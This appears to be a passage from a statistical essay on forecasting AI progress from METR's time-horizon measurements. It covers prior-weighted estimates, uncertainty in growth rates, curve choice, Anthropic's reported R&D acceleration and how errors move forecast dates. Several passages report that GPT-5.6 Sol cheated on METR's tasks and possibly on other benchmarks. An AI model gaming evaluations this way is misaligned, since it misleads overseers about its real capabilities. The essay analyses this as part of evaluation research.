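The weight formula from earlier, w = T/(T + S), needs a prior, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a 2026 forum post, provides a real one. When Opus 4.5 held the record, its author forecast that the best measured horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. On a log scale, this forecast is close to a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.84 doublings, so its variance, T, is 0.71.

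This prior isn't ideal for Sol. It is for a date six months after METR's test, which would make it too high, but its author soon thought it was too low, as the title suggests.

The interval from 13 to 11,400 hours is 9.8 doublings wide. Dividing by 3.92 gives a standard error of 2.5 doublings, so S is 6.2 and

w = 0.71/(0.71 + 6.2) ≈ 0.10.

The best guess moves only from 24 hours to about 27, and the standard deviation falls from 0.84 doublings to 0.80. If the prior is right, adopting the raw estimate of 71 hours instead would give almost nine times the mean squared error of ignoring the test.

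This calculation treats the interval as symmetrical on a log scale, but the interval extends 2.4 doublings below the estimate and 7.3 above it. A symmetrical interval of the same width around 71 hours would run from 2.4 to 2,100 hours, so the calculation treats a horizon of 3 hours as compatible with the data, although the actual interval excludes everything below 13 hours. The calculation also rules out some very long horizons that the actual interval allows.

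The prior is mostly below 71 hours, so the lower side of the interval matters more. As a rough correction, we can use the standard error implied by that side, 2.4/1.96 ≈ 1.25 doublings. S then falls to about 1.6, the weight rises to 0.31, and the best guess becomes 34 hours. The measurement has about three times as much influence as in the symmetrical calculation because it provides real evidence against short horizons, but it provides almost none about how long the horizon might be.

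With METR's usual scoring, the estimate is 11.3 hours and the interval, from 5 to 40 hours, is three doublings wide. The weight is 0.55 and the best guess falls to 16 hours. Someone with this prior would expect a horizon of about 16 hours or about 34, depending on how METR scores the cheating runs. The prior reduces a sixfold disagreement to a twofold one, but it gives no reason to prefer either scoring rule.

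### Why METR could still reach a conclusion

METR nevertheless concluded that Sol's abilities in software and AI research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing systems. It did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or that Sol met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

The time horizon alone could not have supported this conclusion. Its upper limit of 11,400 hours is about five and a half years of full-time work, and even the estimate of 11.3 hours depends on a disputed scoring choice. METR relied on Sol's scores on other benchmarks, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. These served as the prior, and the new measurement was too uncertain to overturn it.

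This is a reasonable way to handle an uninformative estimate, but the conclusion is then only as strong as the other evidence. The benchmark scores came from the company whose system METR was assessing. If Sol also cheated on those benchmarks, its scores probably overstate what it can do without cheating, which would make METR's conclusion more likely to be right. The trend is weaker evidence because, although most new systems have been modest improvements on earlier ones and a sudden leap is therefore unlikely in advance, it can't show whether a particular system is an exception.

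OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it understood the review to be about confidential information and changed none of its conclusions as a result. It warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Nguyen and Fithian say METR's original chart ended with Mythos Preview in May 2026. METR's tracker lists Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among the recent systems without a time horizon. METR says it has limited capacity and publishes a figure for a public system once it has an estimate it can stand behind. This rule keeps the worst measurements off the chart, but it could also leave out the strongest systems more often, because their horizons are the hardest to measure. Anyone fitting a trend to the published points would then have the least data about the most recent progress.

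## Can a few data points tell steady growth from accelerating growth?

A time horizon that doubles at regular intervals follows a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and the slope gives the growth rate in doublings per year. If growth accelerates, the line curves upwards. A few noisy points can give a rough estimate of the slope, but they contain much less information about the curvature.

### The standard error of a growth rate

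Suppose system i comes out at time tᵢ, in years, and its measured horizon on a scale of doublings is

yᵢ = a + gtᵢ + eᵢ,

where g is the growth rate and the errors eᵢ are independent with standard deviation σ. Writing t̄ for the average release date, the least-squares estimate is

estimated growth = sum of (tᵢ − t̄)yᵢ / sum of (tᵢ − t̄)².

The estimate is a weighted sum of the measurements, so its variance is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, which simplifies to

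variance of estimated growth = σ² / sum of (tᵢ − t̄)².

Six systems spread evenly over a year lie 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 years on either side of the average date, and the squares of these six distances sum to 0.7. If the errors have a standard deviation of half a doubling, the standard error of the growth rate is 0.5/√0.7 ≈ 0.60 doublings a year. For a line fitted to six points, the t-distribution gives a multiplier of 2.78 instead of 1.96. With true growth of 3 doublings a year, a typical 95% interval therefore runs from about 1.3 to 4.7 doublings a year, which corresponds to doubling times of 9 to 2.6 months.

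Spreading the systems over a longer period reduces the standard error more than adding systems does. Twelve systems in the same year would reduce it to 0.46, while six systems spread over two years would reduce it to 0.30.

METR's data for 2025 give almost the same result as this invented example. In January 2026 METR published horizons on its enlarged task suite for five systems released in 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes), o3 (121), Claude Opus 4 (101), GPT-5 (214) and Claude Opus 4.5 (320). A straight line fitted to these five points has a slope of 3.1 doublings a year, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 4.8. That is a doubling time of about 118 days (3.9 months), but the points are compatible with anything from 2.5 to 8.5 months.

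The scatter around that line is 0.31 doublings, less than the error of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 doublings per system that METR's intervals imply. With five points this could be luck, but errors shared by all systems would also explain it. Shared errors move the whole line up or down without changing its slope. If they make up a fraction r of the error variance, the standard error of the growth rate and the selection bias are both multiplied by √(1 − r).

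Errors shared only by neighbouring systems do more harm. Systems released a few weeks apart tend to have similar horizons, so the same few tasks largely determine both estimates. If the six systems in the example form three successive pairs, with identical errors within each pair, the standard error rises from 0.60 to 0.81, but a forecaster couldn't detect this from the scatter of the points. METR calculates the intervals for its doubling times by bootstrapping over tasks and runs, which accounts for both kinds of error when they come from the choice of tasks. The bootstrap keeps the list of systems and the start date fixed.

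### How much harder it is to see a bend

To look for acceleration, the forecaster can add a squared term to the line, giving y = a + gt + ct², which lets the growth rate change by 2c every year. The next table shows how much this term adds to the uncertainty if six systems come out each year, evenly spaced, with independent errors of half a doubling. All figures are in doublings a year.

| Period | Systems | Standard error of average growth | Standard error of the change in growth over the period |
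|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 | 0.60 | 4.1 |
| 2 years | 12 | 0.23 | 1.7 |
| 3 years | 18 | 0.13 | 0.95 |
| 6 years | 36 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The change in growth is about seven times as uncertain as the average growth, however long the period. Suppose true growth rises from 2 doublings a year at the start of the period to 4 at the end, so that the doubling time falls from six months to three. If this happens within one year, the change is half a standard error, and the forecaster could easily conclude that growth had slowed. If it happens over three years, the change is 2.1 standard errors and would be statistically significant a little more than half the time. It would take about six years of data for the acceleration to be obvious, and by then it would matter whether a parabola was the right curve.

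### Leverage

The formula for the slope multiplies each measurement by its distance in time from the average date, so systems at either end of the period have the most influence, or *leverage*. In the six-system example, an error of one doubling in the last system changes the estimated growth by 0.71 doublings a year, compared with 0.14 for the same error in the third or fourth system.

METR's figures on its original suite show how strong this effect can be. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days apart in November 2025, with horizons of 173 and 289 minutes. The table shows the doubling time from a line through one system from early in the year and one of these two.

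| First system | Line ends at GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Line ends at Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 165 days | 115 days |
| o3 (April 2025) | 247 days | 137 days |

A trend estimated from two points is unreliable, and fits to five or six points have the same weakness in a milder form. The problem is worse in METR's case because the latest systems also have the noisiest horizons. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, implies a standard error of about 0.95 doublings. If the last of the six systems in the example had an error that large, the standard error of the growth rate would rise from 0.60 to 0.83, and that one system would account for two-thirds of the variance. A fit could give noisier points less weight, but according to Moss's description, METR uses ordinary least squares, which gives Opus 4.6 the same weight as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

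Opus 4.6 had twice the horizon of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which was only two months older. Lee pointed out in April 2026 that this result was above the earlier trend line and did much to create an impression of acceleration, but the interval around the estimate was too wide to show whether the acceleration was real. David Rein of METR wrote at the time, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

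The jump was smaller in the 80% horizons. Commenters on the forum post *METR Time Horizons* (2026) noticed that Opus 4.6 lay roughly on a straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2 on the 80% chart, and one thought the difference suggested that noise had inflated the 50% figure. That is plausible, since a few odd failures on easy tasks can raise a very strong system's 50% horizon while lowering its 80% horizon. Because of the same effect, the 80% chart may understate the jump.

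Leverage can come from a benchmark score as well as from a date. In February 2026, before METR had published horizons for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, one forecaster predicted them from ten other benchmarks. He combined the benchmarks into a single capability score and fitted METR's horizons to that score using eight systems from 2025. His prediction for GPT-5.3-Codex was close to his followers' average guess of 8.7 hours. His prediction for Opus 4.6 was far above their average guess of 7.9 hours, largely because of the model's very high score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles.

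Then Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with many benchmark scores. Adding it to the fit lowered the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 and raised that of SWE-bench Pro. Codex now came out slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, although neither had any new scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out well ahead of both, at 11 hours. Opus had only four scores in the fit, so its estimate depended heavily on the assumed difficulty of ARC-AGI-2, and one more strong result on that benchmark was enough to change that assumption.

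### Choosing the start date

METR's announcement of the enlarged suite gave doubling times for three periods.

| Systems released | Original suite | Enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR published no intervals for the periods since 2024. It didn't test any system from before 2023 on the enlarged suite, so the 197-day figure relies on the old results for those systems.

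Converted to growth rates, the right-hand column is 1.9, 2.8 and 4.1 doublings a year. Acceleration would produce faster growth from later start dates, as seen here. But the three measurements are not independent, because the periods overlap and every system released since 2024 counts in all of them. On the original suite, the uncertainty intervals for the first two periods also overlap widely. Changing the tasks shifts the estimate by about as much as many of the differences people want to explain. For the period since 2023, the new suite shortened the estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131, even though most of the tasks stayed the same. METR notes that the new figure is inside the old interval, but also that the interval describes what an entirely new set of tasks might have given.

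In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This falls between the 89 days since 2024 and the 131 days since 2023. It is also just inside January's interval for the longer period, so it is consistent with an unchanged growth rate. The difference from the 89-day figure could be evidence of a slowdown only if both figures covered comparable systems over comparable periods.

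Choosing the start date after looking at the chart biases a forecaster's estimate in the same way as picking the highest of several noisy scores. Suppose growth is constant at 3 doublings a year for three years, and the forecaster fits a separate line to the six systems in each year. Each slope has a standard error of 0.60. On average, the fastest year will appear to have 3.5 doublings and the slowest 2.5, which correspond to doubling times of 3.4 and 4.8 months, even though the underlying rate is the same. Even if the forecaster knows the long-run rate exactly and tests each year against it at the 5% level, at least one year will look significantly different about 14% of the time.

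The best protection is to name the date of a suspected speed-up first and then wait for new data. Something close to this happened with METR's trend. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues suggested that progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, this suggestion rested on six data points and was fairly speculative. The systems released afterwards could have shown a return to a seven-month doubling time, but the line through the five systems of 2025 has a doubling time of about four months. That supports a speed-up, but two of the objections above still apply. The interval for the growth rate across those five systems includes 1.9 doublings a year, the rate since 2019, and the first of the five was already out when METR made the suggestion.

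Estimates made at the time differed on how fast progress was in 2025. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of around 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically, and judged progress to be perhaps 50% faster than before. By the following January, METR's original suite gave 109 days for the period since 2024, less than either of Greenblatt's yearly figures. *METR Time Horizons* averaged four months for 2024–25 and three months for 2025 alone to get about 3.5 months, but METR's table gives nearly the same two figures for periods starting in 2023 and 2024, respectively.

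In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra calculated that the trend since 2019 implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours at the end of 2026. She wasn't sure whether growth had sped up, so she raised her median forecast to 24 hours.

Other benchmarks are a better check than more argument about start dates, because their errors come from different tasks. *METR Time Horizons* notes that Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks also began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024. Epoch AI looked for a break in the trend on four measures and found acceleration on three. The exception was WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning problems, which had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a real acceleration. Epoch AI also cautions that the three measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can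 check answers automatically and train on them. So growth probably did speed up in 2024, at least on tasks of this kind, but the evidence that it has kept accelerating since then is much weaker.

### Four curves through the same points

Moss's post *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* addresses that second question. METR first estimates each system's horizon and then draws a line through the horizons. Moss instead combined both steps in one item-response model, in which a system's ability depends on its release date. Ability is on a logarithmic scale, so a straight-line rise in ability means exponential growth in horizons. Besides the straight line, Moss tried a parabola, a power law that can bend either way, and an S-curve with a ceiling.

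Moss compared the four fits by how well each predicted results left out one at a time. Their scores differed by at most about six points on a log-likelihood scale, and Moss treated them as equally good. The score is a sum over a very large number of passes and failures, which are not independent, and it has its own standard error, so a six-point difference is weaker evidence than the corresponding likelihood ratio of about 400 (e⁶) suggests. The test is also fairly easy for a growth curve to pass. When only one result is missing, the system's other results still show how able it was, which leaves the curve little to predict. Leaving out the most recent systems altogether would be a harder test and closer to what forecasters do.

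The curves give similar values for the past but different forecasts. The table gives Moss's average dates for two thresholds, with 95% intervals. Some forecasters use the second, 125 years of human work, as the threshold for a system that can automate coding.

| Growth curve | Horizon of one month | Horizon of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential) | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
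| Parabola | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| S-curve with a ceiling | Almost never | Almost never |

For the 125-year threshold, replacing the straight line with a parabola moves the average date by 31 months, which is more than the 28-month width of the straight line's whole interval. An interval calculated for one curve therefore leaves out the largest source of uncertainty, the choice of curve. Moss adds that all the intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats human times as exact. Moss's doubling time for the straight line is 4.3 months, with an interval from 3.7 to 5.1, nearly identical to METR's 131 days. The two analyses agree about the average speed, but neither settles whether growth is accelerating, as expected from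 the table of standard errors.

Moss's power-law fit gave no support for slower-than-exponential growth, yet the S-curve fitted about as well as the other models. These results are compatible because an S-curve can stay nearly straight throughout the available data and level off later. Until it levels off, the data only weakly identify its ceiling.

Moss also fitted a curve that rises to infinity at a particular date, but the estimate of that date barely moved from the prior. In the simplest such curve, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time remaining. If the date is 10 years away, growth will have risen by 30% over the past three years, for example from 2.6 to 3.4 doublings a year. The standard error for a change over three years was 0.95 in the earlier example, so a rise of 0.8 would be too small to detect. A date 30 years away would produce a rise of only 0.3. The data can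 count against a date in the very near future, but forecasters need some other basis for choosing between a date 10 years away, a date 30 years away and no such date at all.

A METR researcher replied in the comments that METR has data going back to 2019, and that some of the curves would probably not fit the earlier trend well. The researcher guessed that a straight line and a power law with a slight upward bend would fit the whole period best. According to METR's tracker, an exponential fit systems released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than either linear growth in the horizon itself or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

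Moss also refitted the four curves to the full series, which is the right place to look for a bend, but the scores moved closer together, with a gap of about three points. Adding the older systems revealed a kink around the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that no single smooth curve matched well. Moss thought two straight lines meeting at about the release of OpenAI's o1 would look better, but didn't fit them. Two straight lines would mean that growth sped up once and then held steady, which leads to a very different forecast from growth that keeps speeding up. If the process changed in 2024, data from before the change are also of little use for estimating the current rate. METR's comparison with a hyperbola ended in March 2025, so it included only the beginning of the faster period.

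When the data points can't distinguish steady from accelerating growth, arguments about causes can help. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster growth to developers' rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from whether its attempts succeed. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing budgets, it can't keep growing so much faster than the budgets do. The post therefore expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, but allowed that AI systems might accelerate research enough to speed up growth instead. A curve fitted to a dozen horizons can't test either of these claims about how AI development works.

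Whether growth looks steady depends on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Suppose that ability rises at a constant rate that normally doubles the horizon twice a year, and that difficulty rises only a fifth as steeply between those two lengths as it does elsewhere. The horizon would then go from 2 to 30 minutes, nearly four doublings, in less than five months instead of two years. On METR's chart this would look like a burst of acceleration followed by a slowdown. The best horizons passed through this range between GPT-4 and the first reasoning models, so part of the kink could come from the scale. Neither METR nor Nguyen and Fithian use release dates to estimate horizons, so the steady exponential METR observed isn't built into the method.

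### Anthropic's rate of improvement

A stronger claim of acceleration came in November 2026 from a different kind of data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the public version of an 11-week study inside the company. Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch AI's index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's systems on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) quotes the report at length and gives METR's interpretation that Anthropic made about two years of progress, at the historical rate, in one year.

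An index built from many benchmarks has less noise in each point than a time horizon that depends on a few long tasks, so a ratio of two slopes can be reasonably precise here. The interval extends further above 1.9 than below it, as is usual when the denominator is also uncertain. Its lower limit of 1.5 is well above 1, the ratio that would mean no acceleration.

That conclusion holds for one index, one set of systems and one break in October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' systems are included. Both 1.1 and 1.4 lie outside the 95% interval, so the interval evidently doesn't account for these choices. The 1.4 estimate may partly measure something different, because other developers may not have sped up as much as Anthropic.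 The 1.1 estimate is harder to reconcile with the conclusion, because it would make the acceleration barely noticeable.

The date of the break, like any other start date, may have been picked after seeing the data. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast transcript, describes the line as suddenly getting about twice as steep around October 2025. If somebody chose October because the line bends there, the ordinary interval is too narrow. The earlier rate could also be unrepresentative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists among METR's caveats that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low. If Anthropic's normal rate were 20% higher than the one METR measured, the acceleration factor would be 1.6 instead of 1.9.

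The latest points again matter most, and here they come from systems that outsiders cannot test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three unreleased systems, whose training finished between July and October 2026. Including new unreleased systems raised Anthropic's estimate of the ratio modestly, from the previously published 1.7 to 1.9, but these systems do more to show the shape of the growth curve. They continue the steeper line, which is hard to reconcile with a single jump. As the newsletter post acknowledges, someone who looked only at public systems could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that growth was equally fast before and after it, because a step and a steeper slope look much the same when there are few later points.

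METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its systems on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and that a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. This range has no stated probability, so it is not a wider confidence interval. It is still more useful than the formal interval for most purposes, because METR could consider the weaknesses of the index and evidence that no formula combines, such as internal records and about 15 interviews. However, it extends only 0.2 beyond the formal interval at each end and leaves out the lowest of the alternative estimates, 1.1.

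Neither range is narrow enough to show whether Anthropic has reached the threshold it set itself. According to 80,000 Hours, that threshold is the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one, and Anthropic said in August that it did not believe its systems had reached it. A speed-up of 2 is inside both ranges and very close to the best estimate. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own view, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The threshold covers only the acceleration caused by AI. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, which would be a speed-up of about 1.7 if it means 80% of the increase over the old rate.

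Outsiders can't do much to narrow this down. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Readers can question the benchmark trend, but they can't check whether the removed evidence would support 1.3 or 3. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

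## How far do these errors move a forecast date?

A forecaster who extends the trend in time horizons needs a starting horizon, a target horizon and a doubling time. An error in either horizon moves the forecast date by the same number of months however distant the target is, but an error in the doubling time moves the date more when the target is more distant.

### An error in the starting level

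If the horizon is H today and doubles every d months, it will be H × 2^(t/d) after t months. Setting this equal to the target G and solving for t gives

time to target = d × log₂(G/H).

Suppose the measured horizon is k times too long, so the true one is H/k. The true time to the target is d × log₂(kG/H), which is longer by

date shift = d × log₂ k.

A tenfold error is 3.32 doublings. It delays the forecast date by about 13 months if the horizon doubles every 4 months and 23 months if it doubles every 7. The target G cancels out of the formula, so the delay is the same for a target horizon of one month as for one of a century.

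Even METR's noisiest measurements look less alarming when converted to months of progress. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans 15 months at 4 months per doubling. Counting GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as success instead of failure makes a forecast date at least 18 months earlier.

Kwa and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, even if their measurements were off by a factor of 10, AI agents would be able to do a large fraction of software tasks that take people days or weeks in under a decade. They estimated that agents' time horizons double every 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240. OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, was 6.5 doublings short of a month of work (167 hours). At 207 days per doubling, that takes 3.7 years, or 5.6 years if o3's horizon was actually ten times shorter. At 240 days per doubling, it takes 6.5 years even with the tenfold error. The forecast of "under a decade"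 therefore survives a tenfold error, but at 207 days per doubling the error moves the date by about two years, which is too much for a forecast of a particular year.

Later results leave even more room for error. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent systems such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week. A month of work is 2.1 doublings from 40 hours. The horizon would reach a month in mid-2027 at METR's latest rate of 3.6 months per doubling, or in early 2028 at 7 months. Kwa and colleagues had extrapolated to a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the 40-hour figure is ten times too long, the new dates move to mid-2028 and about the end of 2029, which are still within that range.

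All this assumes that the error multiplies every system's horizon by the same factor. An error in only the newest systems also changes the slope.

### An error in the growth rate

The 125-year threshold for automated coding equals 250,000 hours of human work. Reaching it from 12 hours takes 14.35 doublings, or 52 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months and 100 months if each takes 7. An error in the doubling time shifts the date by that error times the number of doublings remaining.

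| Target horizon | Doublings from 12 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week (40 hours) | 1.7 | 6 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 1 month (167 hours) | 3.8 | 14 months | 27 months | 13 months |
| 1 year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | 27 months | 52 months | 25 months |
| 125 years (250,000 hours) | 14.35 | 52 months | 100 months | 49 months |

The two doubling times come from different periods, so the difference between them isn't a confidence interval. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023, 107 to 161 days, puts the 125-year horizon 50 to 76 months away. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans 16 months of growth at METR's central estimate of 131 days per doubling. Uncertainty about the starting level matters more for near targets, but uncertainty about the growth rate overtakes it at nine doublings, which is a horizon of about three years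 of work.

An error in the newest system's measurement affects both the starting level and the slope. In the earlier example of six systems spread evenly over a year, with true growth of 3 doublings a year, suppose the last system's measured horizon is twice its true value. The fitted line then ends half a doubling too high, and its slope rises from 3 to 3.7 doublings a year. For a target 14.35 doublings away, the forecast date is almost 13 months too early. The formula for the starting level alone would give 4 months for an error of one doubling. METR's claim is therefore much more reliable for errors that all systems share, such as those caused by a pool of slow human testers, than for a lucky result for the newest system.

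### The required horizon

Forecasters also disagree about the target. Raising it from one month to 125 years adds 10.5 doublings, or 42 months at 4 months per doubling, which is more than three times the effect of a tenfold measurement error. Better measurements of today's systems would not settle this disagreement.

A time horizon of several years doesn't have a clear meaning. In its note on the limitations of time horizons, METR asks whether a system with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or do the project with no help at all. METR concludes that there is no right answer, because all of its tasks are self-contained and none involves repeated contact with a human.

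AI agents may also be able to complete long projects without long horizons. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Ajeya Cotra points out that most software projects that take many months can be split into parts that take a few weeks. In the extreme case, agents that consistently manage 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents acting as managers. She doubts that this would fully work, because splitting up a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. If the horizon starts at 12 hours and doubles every 4 months, it reaches 80 hours after 11 months, two months of work after 19 months, and 125 years of work after 57 months.

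The forecast date also depends on the success rate a task requires. According to METR's note, some tasks are worth automating only if the AI system succeeds at least 98% of the time. With a slope of 1, the logistic curve gives a 98% horizon that is 49 times shorter than the 50% horizon, so it reaches any given length 5.6 doublings, or 22 months, after the 50% horizon does. With a slope of 0.6, the delay is 37 months. METR's tasks can't measure horizons at such high success rates, so a forecast for this kind of work depends on the assumed shape of the curve at those rates.

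### Growth that speeds up

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, extends METR's trend until the horizon is long enough for an "Automated Coder". Witkin's *Against the METR graph* reports that the group has called METR's tasks "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The group's forecasts allow each doubling of the horizon to take less time than the one before.

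If the next doubling takes d months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before it, then N doublings take

d × (1 − r^N)/(1 − r) months.

The table applies this to the 14.35 doublings between 12 hours and 125 years, where the first doubling takes 4 months. The last column gives the delay if the starting horizon is really 1.2 hours.

| Each doubling takes | Time to 125-year horizon | Delay from a tenfold error in the start |
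|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 31 months | 3 months |
| 5% less | 42 months | 6 months |
| The same time | 57 months | 13 months |
| 5% more | 81 months | 28 months |

We can't tell from past horizons which of these rows is right, as Moss's four growth curves showed. In the first row, r^N shrinks towards zero as N grows, so the total time can never exceed 4/0.1 = 40 months. The horizon becomes infinite by then, whether it starts at 12 hours or 12 nanoseconds. The blogger titotal objected to a curve of this kind in a 2025 critique of the timeline models behind *AI 2027*, because the assumed shape determines the answer much more than the measurements do. The forecasters accepted some of titotal's corrections but still defended faster-than-exponential growth.

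One reasonable argument for such growth is that a system able to do everything people can do would have no maximum task length, so its horizon would be infinite, which a steady exponential never reaches. METR's note calls this a good argument for faster growth eventually, but it doesn't establish when the speed-up begins or whether each doubling takes 10% or 2% less time than the last. According to the note, changing the parameter that controls this in a later AI Futures model can move the forecast for the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

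AI Futures' published dates have also moved a lot. 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, a Japanese technology column, reported that the December 2025 version of AI Futures' model put the Automated Coder at about May 2031 and superintelligence at about July 2034. These dates were roughly four years later than before. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their dates earlier. All of them now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

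The biggest single reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. They estimate that AI's contribution to this speed-up is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi quotes Eli Lifland as saying that his median date moved from about 2030 to 2027.

The update therefore depends on an estimated growth rate, and METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 times or 3 times. A milestone 48 months away at the old pace would be 37 months away at 1.3 times that pace, 24 months at twice and 16 months at three times. If the pace doubled in November 2026, a date in mid-2030 would move forward only to about September 2028. A median in 2027 also requires the acceleration to continue, or other evidence that the milestone is closer than it seemed. Zvi agrees that timelines should be shorter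 but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

The acceleration is more likely to continue if AI caused it, because better systems would then speed up research further. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but Anthropic removed the supporting evidence from the public report. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

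The benchmark scores are consistent with a wide range of dates. Anthropic's capability index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. Naam's rule of thumb is that five points on Epoch AI's similar index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. If the rule also holds for Anthropic's index, the doubling time fell from 4 months to about 2, which would cut the time for 14.35 doublings from 57 months to 30. With METR's alternative estimates of the speed-up, which range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, the same rule gives between 52 and 20 months.

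### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's horizons come from tasks that a computer can score. Naam compared such horizons with data on AI agents' performance in real work at AI companies. The agents had an 80% success rate on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for faulty tools. The horizons he predicts from Epoch AI's index are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

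A constant gap of this size is an error in the level. It delays a forecast date by five doublings or slightly more, which is 20 to 21 months if each doubling takes 4 months. Differences between kinds of work can be even larger. In its note, METR reports that horizons for using a computer through its visual interface are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, which would mean a delay of 21 to 27 months if both horizons double every 4 months.

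Part of Naam's gap may come from differences in how long people take to do the same task. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some issues from METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The AI systems' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times and lower than the maintainers' times would predict. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect how long its own researchers would take, this difference could account for most of the factor of 33, leaving a factor of about 2 to 7 for other causes.

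Naam also argues that the gap is widening, which would mean the estimated growth rate is wrong. He says OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Google published figures for only one period, so its figures can't show a trend.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives enough data for a rough check. Between March and October 2026, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we place each result at the midpoint of its time range on a log scale, 2.8 or 5.7 hours, we can draw a logistic curve through each month's two points.

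| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of curve | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much more slowly than METR's. At that rate, 14.35 doublings take 72 months instead of 52. The 80% horizon hardly grew, because the curve became flatter. Naam may therefore be right about slow growth at 80% success, but at 50% most of the gap is in the length of the horizon rather than its growth rate.

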